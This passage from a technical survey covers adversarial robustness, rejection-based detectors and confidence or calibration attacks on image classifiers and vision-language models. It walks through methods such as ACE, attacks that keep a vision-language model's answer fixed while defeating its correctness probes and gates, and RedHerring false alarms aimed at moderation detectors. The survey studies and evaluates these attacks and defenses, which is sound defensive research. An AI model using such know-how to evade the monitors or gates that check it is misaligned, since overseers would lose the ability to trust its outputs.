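The unaltered picture counts as one of its versions, so the error includes mistakes made without an attack. If 950 of 1,000 pictures have an accepted version, and 380 of those have an accepted version with a wrong label, the error is 40%. Rejecting an attacked picture does not count as an error.

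The formula covers every possible version of a picture, but evaluators can check only the versions their attacks find. Stutz and colleagues ran up to seven attacks for each kind of change, most of which maximized the model's confidence in any wrong class. The main attack undid each step that failed to raise this confidence and retried with a smaller one. They used up to 50 restarts and, for each picture, kept the adversarial example that received the highest confidence across all attacks.

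These are the percentage errors after rejection for ordinary adversarial training on batches that were half clean ("ordinary") and for the new method ("calibrated"). Both methods used only L∞ changes in training, of up to 0.3 on MNIST and up to 0.03 (7.7 brightness steps) on the other two datasets.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, calibrated | SVHN, ordinary | SVHN, calibrated | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, calibrated |
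|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, training budget | 62.7 | 68.4 | 56.0 | 39.1 | 1.7 | 7.4 |
| L∞, larger budget | 93.7 | 92.4 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 100 | 11.9 |
| L2 | 98.4 | 52.2 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 81.5 | 0.3 |
| L1 (sum of changes) | 98.4 | 58.8 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 24.6 | 1.8 |
| L0 (few pixels) | 74.4 | 23.0 | 73.6 | 3.5 | 23.9 | 14.8 |
| Border of the picture only | 78.7 | 66.1 | 33.6 | 3.7 | 73.7 | 0.2 |

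The larger L∞ budget was 0.4 on MNIST and 0.06 elsewhere. The L2 budget of 2 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN also went beyond the training attacks, which could change an input by an L2 distance of at most 1.66.

On CIFAR-10, the new method did slightly worse than ordinary adversarial training against the attack used in training, and hardly better when that attack's budget was doubled. It did better against other kinds of perturbation and on clean images, where its error after rejection was 6.7%, compared with 15.5% for ordinary adversarial training. Its results on SVHN and MNIST were much better, although on MNIST ordinary adversarial training again did better against the attack used in training.

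On SVHN at the training budget, the best single attack run came close to the combined result of all runs on the ordinary network (52.1% error versus 56.0%), but not on the calibrated network (23.6% versus 39.1%). Stutz and colleagues conclude that their network is harder to break. But even the best run against it missed many adversarial examples that other runs found, so all the runs together may still have missed some.

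### Adding a learned correction

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, start from *true confidence*, the probability the network gives to the true class. No detector can compute this score in use, because the true class is unknown. Under a ten-step PGD attack, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 53.6% of images correctly. Rejecting images by ordinary confidence, with a threshold that rejected at most 5% of correctly classified images, raised accuracy on the accepted images to 57.2%. Rejecting by true confidence raised it to 88.8%.

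When the ordinary confidence is above one half, true confidence distinguishes right predictions from wrong ones. If the predicted class is right, the two scores are equal, so true confidence is also above one half. If the predicted class is wrong, it has more than half of the probability, so true confidence is below one half.

The true label is unknown in use, so Pang and colleagues train a small extra network to estimate a correction A between 0 and 1, and reject by

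rectified confidence = confidence × A

The ideal A is the true confidence divided by the confidence. For a picture that the network labels a dog with confidence 0.8, the ideal A is 1 if the picture shows a dog. If it shows a cat, and the network gives cat 0.15, the ideal A is about 0.19, and multiplying the confidence by A lowers it to 0.15.

They prove that an imperfect correction can still separate right answers from wrong ones if A is off by at most ξ/2, where ξ is less than 1, and the network accepts only confidences c above 1/(2 − ξ).

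1. For a right answer, A is at least 1 − ξ/2. The product is therefore more than (1 − ξ/2) / (2 − ξ), which is exactly one half.
2. For a wrong answer, the true class has at most 1 − c. The product is therefore at most 1 − c + cξ/2, or 1 − c(1 − ξ/2), which is less than one half.

With ξ = 0.2, for example, A may be off by 0.1 and the confidence must be above 0.556. Pang and colleagues say this property prevents an attacker from fooling both the label and the rectified confidence, but it does so only where A is accurate, and the attacker can try to make A inaccurate. If an attack raises A for the mislabelled cat from 0.19 to 0.9, the product becomes 0.72 and the picture passes. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because A is now off by 0.71, more than the theorem's condition allows. Nobody can check that condition for a given picture without knowing its true label.

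The measured gains were small. Under a 100-step PGD attack at 8/255 that ignored the rejection rule, the correction raised accuracy on accepted pictures from 57.3% to 58.2% for ordinary adversarial training and from 51.7% to 53.9% for confidence-calibrated training.

Pang and colleagues also searched for the smallest change that would fool both the classifier and the rejection rule. On CIFAR-10, fooling the classifier alone took an L2 change of 0.87, and fooling both took 3.28. With the better of the two other rejection methods tested, fooling both took 2.70. However, they counted an attack as successful only if its score was above the median for training pictures. A rule that accepts 95% of correctly classified pictures would have a much lower threshold, so an attacker would probably need a smaller change in practice.

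Their tests also raised doubts about confidence-calibrated training. Accuracy on the pictures accepted by the confidence threshold dropped from 51.7% to 34.2% when they replaced an attack without a fixed target with one that tried each wrong class in turn, even though the new attack was not designed to get past the threshold. For TRADES, another form of adversarial training, the same change lowered accuracy only from 57.6% to 53.7%. The difference may be because confidence-calibrated training makes the probabilities nearly flat around each picture, which gives an attack without a fixed target little direction to follow.

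### Making rejection count as a failure

None of these measures penalizes the defender for rejecting an attacked picture. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues object in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) that rejection can have serious drawbacks. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to take over the driving.

They therefore measure *robustness with rejection* at a level α between 0 and 1. A picture counts as a success if it meets two conditions:

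- The network accepts and correctly labels every version with a change of at most αε.
- The network rejects or correctly labels every version with a larger change, up to ε.

At α = 0, only the clean picture has to be accepted. At α = 1, rejection never helps, and the measure is ordinary accuracy under attack. Estimating the measure takes two attacks on each picture, one to find an accepted wrong answer within ε and one to find a rejection within αε.

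For each wrong class separately, the attack on confidence thresholds maximized the logarithm of that class's probability, using several step sizes and restarts. Chen and colleagues combined it with AutoAttack. Against rectified confidence, the attack maximized the wrong class's probability multiplied by A. They retrained all the networks and set the thresholds to reject about 1% of correctly classified clean pictures on MNIST and 5% on the other datasets. These are the percentages of successes at α = 0:

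| Method | MNIST, 0.3 | MNIST, 0.4 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 84.7 | 0 | 45.1 | 11.7 | 47.6 | 10.8 |
| Same, with confidence threshold | 91.6 | 0 | 46.1 | 11.8 | 50.0 | 10.5 |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 83.2 | 75.5 | 45.3 | 5.5 | 27.7 | 8.8 |
| Rectified confidence | 91.2 | 0 | 44.8 | 11.5 | 48.8 | 11.3 |
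| Adversarial training, with consistency check | 96.1 | 90.4 | 55.8 | 14.7 | 56.7 | 17.1 |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, confidence-calibrated training did far worse than adversarial training without rejection. Its resistance to larger L∞ changes held up on MNIST but not on SVHN. Stutz and colleagues had reported an error of 53.1% on SVHN at a budget of 0.06, but in the new test, at 0.063, the network failed on 94.5% of pictures. The new measure also counts rejected clean pictures as failures, but the network rejected only 7.7% of them, and the stricter threshold should have helped the defender. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results to their stronger attacks, although differences between the trained networks may also have contributed.

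They tested only L∞ changes, so they did not check the claims by Stutz and colleagues about L2, L1 and L0 changes. Pang and colleagues did test a shorter L2 attack, of length 0.5, and found no advantage for calibrated training, which had 67.1% accuracy on accepted pictures, compared with 69.1% for ordinary adversarial training.

Rectified confidence did about as well as a plain confidence threshold on the same kind of network. Pang and colleagues measured a small advantage for it, but that advantage disappeared at a perturbation size of 8/255 under attacks that accounted for the correction.

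Counting the rejection of slightly changed pictures as an error lowered the calibrated network's score most. At α = 0.05 on CIFAR-10, its success rate at 8/255 fell from 27.7% to 0%, while the plain confidence threshold lost only 0.1 percentage points. For every picture in the test, the attacks found either a wrong answer within the full 8/255 budget or a rejection within 0.4 of a brightness step. Ordinary image files can't store so small a change, but larger changes also lead to rejection. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues found a rejected change of at most 0.02, about five brightness steps, for 99.3% of pictures. The network is trained to behave this way. Its target confidence is already down to 0.55 at a change of 0.02, which is 6.7% of the MNIST training budget.

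The last row of the table shows their own method, a consistency check that runs a short PGD attack on each incoming image and rejects the image if its label changes. It did best at every budget in the table, but they also designed the attacks used against it.

### From a detector to a classifier

How much could any rejection rule add? Tramèr's comparison of detectors with classifiers, which already cast doubt on the early claims for noise tests, gives a general limit. Say that a detector *handles* a picture x at distance ε if it accepts x with the right label, and if it rejects or correctly labels every picture within ε of x. From such a detector, one can build a classifier that never rejects:

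1. Run the detector on the incoming picture. If it accepts, give its label.
2. If it rejects, search all pictures within ε/2 of the incoming one for any that the detector accepts, and give that picture's label. If there is none, guess.

This classifier correctly labels every picture that the detector handles, even after an attacker has changed it by up to ε/2. If the detector accepts the attacked picture, the label is right because the change is smaller than ε. If the detector rejects it, the search can always find the original, and any other picture it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so that label is right too.

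A detector that handles 90% of pictures at 8/255 therefore yields a classifier that is at least 90% accurate under attack at 4/255. The proof works for any measure of distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. It doesn't cover attacks that add a patch to the picture, because the usual measure of a patch's size lacks this property.

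Conversely, a classifier that resists changes of ε/2 can be made to detect attacks of size ε by rejecting every picture that has a differently labelled picture within ε/2. Suppose an attacker moves x by ε and gets a wrong label. The halfway point is within ε/2 of x, so the classifier labels it correctly. It is also within ε/2 of the attacked picture, which has a different label, so the rule rejects the attacked picture. The consistency check of Chen and colleagues approximates this rule, using PGD in place of a complete search. To avoid rejecting too many clean pictures on CIFAR-10, it searches only 1.4 brightness steps around the picture, though the proof would need 4 for attacks of 8.

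The reverse construction shows how much robustness rejection might add. When Tramèr wrote, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data was about 79% accurate at 4/255. Complete search would have turned it into a detector robust on about 79% of pictures at 8/255. According to Pang and colleagues, even the strongest classifiers without rejection, some of them trained on extra data, then struggled to exceed 67% accuracy at that budget. However, the detector might also reject up to 21% of clean pictures.

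### Suspicion without disproof

Tramèr's argument depends on the robust but slow classifier needing no more training data than the detector it is built from. The existence of such a classifier would not be surprising by itself, because people easily recognize slightly altered pictures. Adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training pictures but does much worse on new ones, which suggests that robustness is limited by a lack of data rather than computing power. If so, a slow search at test time shouldn't greatly improve robustness, and a detector that implies such an improvement probably has a faulty evaluation.

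One paper claimed that its detector handles at least 75% of CIFAR-10 images at an L2 distance of 2.9. This would imply that a classifier exists with 75% accuracy under attack at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Another paper claimed success on MNIST at a distance of 8.9, more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class.

This doesn't prove that such detectors are impossible. Tramèr says he doesn't know whether unlimited computation could make classifiers more robust, and a detector's inventors might have made a breakthrough without noticing. Among certified defences, whose figures are proven rather than measured by attacks, detectors and classifiers have similar results. The best certified detector handled 37% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly at 8/255, and the best certified classifier had 39% accuracy at 4/255.

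The same check applies to confidence-calibrated training. Its error on CIFAR-10 is 52.2% at an L2 distance of 2, so after allowing for rejected clean pictures, the network would correctly handle between about 43% and 48% of inputs. That would imply a classifier with the same accuracy at a distance of 1. Tramèr lists 66% for the best classifier at 0.85 and 36% at 1.35, so the claim is believable. The MNIST error of 0.3% at a distance of 3 is harder to judge, because it implies more than 98% accuracy at 1.5 and the nearest figure Tramèr gives is 72% at 2.1.

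Passing this check is weak evidence that a detector works. Roth and colleagues' noise test passed even though logit matching had already reduced its detection rate to zero. It passed because its claimed performance amounted to handling about 66% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, well below the 79% that known classifiers made plausible.

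## Attacks that change confidence but leave the predicted class alone

Nearly all the attacks described so far make the classifier mislabel an image, then try to keep a detector from flagging it. An attacker can also leave every predicted label unchanged and alter only the confidence. This harms systems that use confidence to decide which predictions to act on, and monitoring accuracy would not reveal it.

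### Selective prediction

In *selective prediction*, a system answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise defers, often to a person. Its *coverage* is the share of inputs it answers, and its *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. Most of the systems below apply a threshold to an ordinary network rather than one trained to defer.

Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and a classifier makes these ten predictions:

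| Picture | Prediction | Confidence before | Answered? | Confidence after | Answered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.99 | yes | 0.88 | yes |
| 2 | right | 0.97 | yes | 0.85 | yes |
| 3 | right | 0.95 | yes | 0.78 | no |
| 4 | right | 0.93 | yes | 0.75 | no |
| 5 | right | 0.90 | yes | 0.72 | no |
| 6 | right | 0.86 | yes | 0.66 | no |
| 7 | right | 0.82 | yes | 0.60 | no |
| 8 | right | 0.70 | no | 0.52 | no |
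| 9 | wrong | 0.65 | no | 0.93 | yes |
| 10 | wrong | 0.55 | no | 0.90 | yes |

Before the attack, the system answers seven pictures, all correctly. Afterward, it answers four and gets two wrong, although the classifier's accuracy is still 80%. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.70 to get seven answers again, 29% of them are wrong, compared with 20% if the system answered every picture.

The *area under the risk-coverage curve* summarizes this across all thresholds. It is the average selective risk as the system answers only the picture it is most confident about, then the top two, and so on up to all ten. Here it rises from 3.1% to 48.6%, the highest value possible with two mistakes in ten.

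Changing only the confidence can take much less of the perturbation budget than changing the label. In the linear cat-and-dog example, making the classifier label a cat as a dog with a margin of 0.5 takes 6.2 brightness steps if the cat was correctly labelled with a margin of 1. Lowering that cat's margin to 0.5 without changing its label takes 2.1 steps. If the classifier already mislabels another cat as a dog with a margin of 0.3, raising that margin to 0.5 takes only 0.8 steps, because the dog logit is already higher than the cat logit.

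Thresholds based on a Lipschitz constant don't stop an attacker from raising the margin of a picture the model already mislabels until the detector accepts it. They guarantee only that no attack within the budget can turn a correctly labelled picture into an accepted mistake. With L = 10 and a budget of 0.5, the threshold is 7.07, but the bound allows a mistake with a margin of 1 to reach 8.07.

### The ACE attack

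Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, introduced the Attack on Confidence Estimation, or ACE. Its objective is to give wrong predictions more confidence than right ones without changing any predicted class. For each picture, it works like this:

1. Compute the gradient of the predicted class's confidence with respect to the pixels, and keep only the sign of each value.
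2. If the prediction is right, move every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, move every value by ε in the direction that raises the confidence.
3. If the predicted class has changed, go back to the original picture, halve ε and try again, up to a limit of 15 tries. If every try fails, leave the picture alone.

The white-box version uses the target network's own gradient. The black-box version uses the gradient of ten other networks, all ResNet50s, and asks the target only for its predicted class. These are the average selective risks on ImageNet, with softmax confidence as the score:

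| Network | Accuracy, before and after | No attack | White-box, ε = 0.005 | Black-box, ε = 0.005 | Black-box, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.0% | 7.0% | 55.5% | 43.7% | 45.7% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.7% | 6.9% | 55.3% | 18.5% | 30.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9% | 9.0% | 62.5% | 23.7% | 31.8% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.2% | 6.7% | 52.2% | 21.0% | 36.0% |
| VGG16 | 73.5% | 8.1% | 57.2% | 20.8% | 29.8% |

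The white-box attack on EfficientNetB0 almost completely reversed the ranking by confidence. The average risk reached 55.3%, and it would be about 55.8% if every mistake had higher confidence than every right answer. The black-box attack harmed ResNet50 most, probably because the ten other networks shared its architecture.

Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked three other ways of measuring confidence, with these white-box results at ε = 0.005:

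- An *ensemble* averages the probabilities of several networks. For five ResNet50 networks, the average risk rose from 6.4% to 52.3%.
- *Monte Carlo dropout* runs the network repeatedly, like the dropout detector that Carlini and Wagner attacked, and measures the uncertainty of the averaged prediction. For 30 runs of MobileNetV2, the average risk rose from 9.5% to 62.3%. An attack on this uncertainty score itself did slightly less harm than an attack on ordinary softmax confidence.
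- *SelectiveNet* has a separate output that learns which pictures to accept. On CIFAR-10, the share of mistakes among the pictures accepted by a VGG16 version rose from 0.7% to 8.3%.

The SelectiveNet result is close to the worst possible. The network mislabelled 6.46% of all pictures and accepted 77.8% of all pictures. If it had accepted every picture it mislabelled, the error rate among accepted pictures would have been 8.30%, and the measured rate was 8.29%.

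Ensembles did help against smaller changes. At ε = 0.0005, the average risk was 13.4% for ten networks and 26.9% for one. An EfficientNetB0 trained partly on adversarial examples also did better than the ordinary one at this ε (14.5% compared with 29.2%), but slightly worse at ε = 0.005.

Rounding to whole brightness steps would erase many of the white-box changes. A budget of 0.005 is 1.3 steps, and after two halvings it is 0.3 steps, which rounds to zero. The average change at the 0.005 budget was 0.5 to 0.7 steps. The black-box attacks at 0.05 changed pixel values by 5 to 7 steps on average, so rounding should matter much less for them.

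### The need for correctness labels

ACE requires the attacker to know whether each prediction is correct before choosing whether to raise or lower its confidence. An attacker who submits one doctored photograph usually knows what it shows, but one who wants to spoil the ranking of thousands of other people's pictures usually doesn't, and would also need a way to alter them. When the attacker guesses wrong, the attack helps the defender by raising confidence in a correct answer or lowering it in an incorrect one.

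Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge this weakness for large-scale attacks and suggest two ways around it. The attacker could use another accurate model to estimate the true labels, or could ignore them and favour one class. For example, an attacker who wanted to bankrupt a lender could raise the confidence of every prediction to approve a loan and lower the confidence of every prediction to refuse one.

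Even with correctness labels, the attacker can get a wrong answer accepted only if the classifier already makes that mistake. If the classifier labels a picture correctly, ACE can only get that answer rejected.

### Overconfidence and underconfidence

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) studies lowering and raising confidence separately. An *underconfidence attack* reduces the gap between the two highest probabilities, and an *overconfidence attack* raises the highest probability. Both leave the predicted class unchanged, and neither needs correctness labels.

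They measured the harm mainly by *expected calibration error*, or ECE. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of its predictions with confidence 0.9 are right. To calculate ECE, one groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. These are the results of score-based black-box attacks on ResNet-50 networks:

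| Dataset | Accuracy | Measure | No attack | Underconfidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | ECE | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | Mean confidence | 0.916 | 0.465 | 0.996 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 96.6% | ECE | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 96.6% | Mean confidence | 0.936 | 0.605 | 0.992 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 97.2% | ECE | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 |
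| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 97.2% | Mean confidence | 0.980 | 0.591 | 0.998 |

By this measure, overconfidence attacks look almost harmless, and on Caltech-101 the attack even improved calibration. This is because most predictions were right, so confidence near 1 was close to the accuracy. The attacks can do much more harm to selective prediction. On CIFAR-100, mean confidence after the attack was 0.996. Even if every correct prediction had confidence 1, the 11.9% of predictions that were wrong would have a mean confidence of about 0.97, so a threshold of 0.9 would accept most of them.

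Lowering confidence also took fewer queries than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images with confidence near 0.9, a drop of 0.1 took 8.5 queries on average, and a rise of 0.1 took 36.5. For a vision transformer, a network built on attention layers, the figures were 20 and 884. Part of this difference comes from measuring confidence as a probability. If only one other class has a significant probability, lowering confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the logit margin by 0.8, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the margin by 2.4.

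Existing attack detectors often did worse on these attacks than on attacks that change the label. On CIFAR-100, a detector that looks for unusual frequencies had an AUROC of 1.00 against an ordinary black-box attack, 0.71 against the underconfidence version and 0.52 against the overconfidence version. But another detector, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from typical ones, had an AUROC of 0.97 against white-box overconfidence attacks.

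### Defences against calibration attacks

Obadinma and colleagues tested defences against a combined attack that lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones. Like ACE, this attack needs correctness labels. These are the ECEs of the ResNet-50 networks after the attack:

| Defence | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.606 | 0.397 | 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling (divides all logits by a constant) | 0.643 | 0.347 | 0.396 |
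| Splines (correct confidence using a fitted curve) | 0.681 | 0.104 | 0.129 |
| Adversarial training | 0.431 | 0.079 | 0.160 |
| Adversarial training on calibration attacks | 0.504 | 0.264 | 0.324 |
| AAA (adjusts the network's outputs) | 0.225 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| Compression scaling | 0.218 | 0.065 | 0.097 |

Compression scaling, a defense designed for these attacks, moves low confidences into a narrower, higher range on the assumption that most predictions are right. This can restore calibration without making selective prediction work again. If the rescaling keeps the predictions in the same order, mistakes that ranked above right answers still do. A classifier with 97% accuracy that reported a confidence of 0.97 for every traffic sign would be almost perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use those confidences to find its mistakes.

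Training on calibration attacks did worse than ordinary adversarial training on all three datasets. Three highly robust CIFAR-100 networks from RobustBench changed less under attack, with ECEs rising from 0.14 to 0.19 before the attack to 0.21 to 0.25 after it. However, they were already poorly calibrated before the attack, and their accuracy was only 62% to 69%.

### Vision-language models

In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. They changed pictures by at most 8/255 while keeping the model's written answer identical, character for character. During the attack, each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer had to keep a fixed logit margin over its strongest rival. They then saved the picture in whole brightness steps and reran the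 model to check the answer, so rounding can't explain their results, though it might explain some of ACE's.

They attacked seven confidence scores. One was the probability of the answer's tokens. Two came from probes, small classifiers that estimate from the model's internal activations whether the answer is right. Two measured how stable the answer was when the model was disturbed internally. The last two were a probe that takes the answer into account and a combination of the individual scores.

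The table gives the median AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, as a range over three sets of questions. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

| Model | No attack | Attacker knows which answers are right | Attacker doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.29 to 0.39 |
| Molmo2-4B | 0.78 to 0.80 | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0.29 to 0.37 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.75 to 0.83 | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.30 to 0.35 |
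| Gemma-3-12B | 0.73 to 0.77 | 0.01 to 0.09 | 0.36 to 0.44 |

With correctness labels, the attack brought the AUROC below 0.5, the level of random guessing, in 83 of the 84 combinations of score, model and question set. In the other combination, the probe that takes the answer into account had an AUROC of 0.52 for Molmo2-4B on one question set.

The last column gives results for an attacker without the labels ACE requires. This attacker assumed that high-confidence answers were right, so it lowered scores that started high and raised scores that started low. That assumption holds more often when the confidence score is better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Exactly reversing a ranking with an AUROC of 0.8, for instance, gives an AUROC of 0.2. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this attack on only two of the seven scores, because the others had no separate data for deciding what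 counted as high.

An attack that keeps the model's answer fixed can still change the probabilities of words the model didn't choose. When the researchers also limited that change, 62% of the attack's effect on one of the probes remained, and 36% remained under a limit four times as strict. So the attack works partly, but not only, by changing those other probabilities.

They also tested a gate that accepted 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images. Under attack, it accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. For InternVL3.5-2B on one question set, accuracy among accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%. In all 12 combinations of model and question set, an attack aimed at the gate made the accepted answers less accurate than all answers taken together, after adjusting for how often each model is normally wrong.

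Training the probes to resist the attack made them less useful on clean pictures. For Gemma-3-12B on one question set, stronger training raised a probe's AUROC under attack from 0.06 to 0.39 but lowered it on clean pictures from 0.87 to 0.63. A separate model that checked the answers was more robust when the attacker had no access to it. Its average AUROC fell from 0.66 on clean pictures to 0.57 on pictures altered to fool the first model. The average was 0.48 when the attacker could query the checking model's scores, and 0.29 when the attacker had its gradients.

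The attack on the models' own scores needs white-box access and a separate search for each picture, and it doesn't transfer well between models. Compressing the attacked picture as a JPEG at quality 50 reduced the range over which the attacker could move the score by between a quarter and two thirds. With long answers, the two probes still had AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.62 under attack on two of the four models. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not attack methods that compare several generated answers.

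### False alarms on purpose

An attacker can also make a detector unreliable by triggering it when the classifier is right. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes a website where a text classifier checks posts, a detector looks for signs of attack, and moderators review the posts it flags. Enough false alarms could waste the moderators' time and lead the company to switch the detector off.

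The attack finds a word that matters to the classifier and uses a language model to generate words to insert beside it. It looks for an insertion that triggers the detector while the classifier still predicts the correct label. If no insertion works, the attack keeps the one that changes the detector's score most and tries another word. The attacker needs scores from both the classifier and the detector, which a website might not reveal.

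Rusert tested three detectors on news articles and film reviews. Their accuracy on texts that hadn't fooled the classifier fell by 39, 62 and 39 percentage points on average, while classifier accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points. The share of texts that set off a detector rose most on short film reviews, from 12.6% to 92.3% for one detector. The texts had been altered, so these are false alarms only in the sense that the classifier was right. In a small study, three annotators agreed with the detector on 41% of these texts, compared with 87% of unaltered ones.

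### When high confidence cancels an alarm

Rusert proposes a defence called Confidence Check, which ignores a detector's alarm if the classifier's confidence is above a threshold. The idea is that attacks on the classifier tend to lower its confidence, while RedHerring leaves it high. With a threshold of about 0.9 on four-class news articles, one detector's accuracy on RedHerring texts rose from 34.9% to 82.6%, but the share of ordinary attacks it caught fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. Those attacks had all fooled the classifier, so the 7.9% that the check let through were texts the classifier had mislabelled with high confidence.

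The defence fails against an attacker who raises the wrong label's confidence above 0.9. With four classes, this requires a logit margin between 2.2 and 3.3, depending on how the other classes share the remaining probability. The defence then ignores every alarm about such a text, however strong the other evidence of an attack. *SafetyNet* accepted an input only if it passed both an activation test and a margin test. Confidence Check accepts an input if it passes either the detector or the confidence threshold, so it is easier to evade than the detector alone.

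Rusert tested the check only on attacks that did not try to evade it. High confidence may be harder to reach in text than in images, because each change replaces or adds a whole word and the text must keep its meaning. But the 7.9% that got through reached high confidence even though the attacker wasn't aiming for it.

An attacker who wants false alarms can also get around the check by keeping the right label and lowering the classifier's confidence in it to, say, 0.85. Two of the five RedHerring examples that Rusert prints already have confidences this low (0.58 and 0.83), so the check would not remove their alarms.

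In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested confidence gates on text classifiers against attacks that do change the label. Ranking answers from least to most confident placed manipulated answers above clean ones on four of five systems, but a gate set to flag at most 5% of clean answers still missed many manipulated ones.

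## Checking a confident prediction by perturbing the input again

An attacker can raise or lower the network's confidence, so a defender may want a second check that doesn't rely on it. One option is to change the input image slightly, run the network again and see whether the prediction changes. The noise tests of 2019 worked this way, and attacks that copied the logits of natural images defeated them. Newer detectors use a wider range of changes, and some measure the effects inside the network.

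### Six mild changes to the picture

Kalita and Singh make six altered copies of each picture. They rotate it by 2 degrees, brighten it by 10%, raise its contrast by 10%, add weak Gaussian noise, blur it slightly and recompress it as a JPEG at quality 75. From the network's answers they compute three numbers:

- *Label stability* is the share of copies that keep the original label.
- *Confidence deviation* is the average change in the highest probability, ignoring signs.
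- The *consistency score* is the average of label stability and 1 minus the confidence deviation.

Suppose the network labels a picture a cat with confidence 0.90. It gives five of the six perturbed copies the same label, with confidences of 0.88, 0.91, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.80. It labels the JPEG copy a dog with confidence 0.60. Label stability is 5/6, or 0.83. The confidence deviation is 0.08, so the consistency score is (0.83 + 0.92) / 2, or 0.88.

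On unaltered pictures, this score was worse at detecting errors than plain confidence. These are the AUROCs for three groups of networks. The "frozen" networks keep features learned on ImageNet and train only a new last layer.

| Networks | Confidence | Consistency score | Label stability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
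| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |

For the frozen convolutional networks, the score was 0.057 below confidence and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

The inequality behind Lipschitz certificates explains why the perturbed copies add so little. A change to the picture can flip the label only if the logit margin is at most √2 times the distance that the logits move. The detector already has the margin from the original picture, so the copies help only if the logits move farther for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same margin. When Kalita and Singh compared predictions with similar margins, the distance moved had an AUROC of 0.515 for detecting errors, hardly better than guessing.

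The check was least useful on confident predictions. Among those with a confidence of at least 0.90, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, compared with 0.773 for the margin.

### The reversal under attack

This explanation leaves room for an exception. If an attack has raised the margin artificially, blurring or recompressing the picture may undo part of the attack and reveal what the margin hides. Kalita and Singh predicted before running the experiment that consistency would beat confidence on attacked pictures. They then attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks with PGD that ignored the detector. These are the AUROCs for telling attacked pictures from clean ones:

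| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Consistency score, six changes | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Consistency score, noise only | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Movement of the last hidden layer's features | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

At 2/255, attacked pictures had higher confidence than clean ones in about 63% of pairs, yet the consistency score ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

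The noise-only version also fell below 0.5 at the larger budgets, so attacked pictures were usually more stable under weak noise than clean ones. The full score also got worse as the budget grew, presumably because the attack could push the picture deeper into the wrong class. Measuring how far the features moved worked better than comparing labels and confidences.

Confidence would detect the same attacks better if the rule were reversed to flag *high* confidence, with AUROCs of 0.63, 0.90 and 0.98. At the two larger budgets, the reversed rule would beat the consistency score while needing only one run of the network, although an attacker could evade it by stopping the attack sooner. The consistency score, however, flags both attacks and ordinary errors with the same rule. On a mixture of clean pictures and pictures attacked at 2/255, its AUROC for finding errors was 0.87, compared with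 0.32 for confidence.

Natural noise can make confidence misleading in a similar way. On CIFAR-10 images with four kinds of added noise, the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. But when Kalita and Singh also trained a combined detector on other kinds of damage, such as blur, and tested it on noise, adding the consistency measures raised its AUROC by only 0.002.

### An attack that rewards stability

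Kalita and Singh also attacked their own detector, on four of the networks. The attack takes 20 steps of ε/8 and maximizes

(cross-entropy for the true label) − λ × (average instability of the six copies)

A copy's instability is its cross-entropy for the label that the network currently gives the attacked picture, plus the change in confidence. JPEG compression has no useful gradient, so the attack computes its gradient as if compression left the picture unchanged. The results were:

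| Budget | λ | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC, attacked against clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
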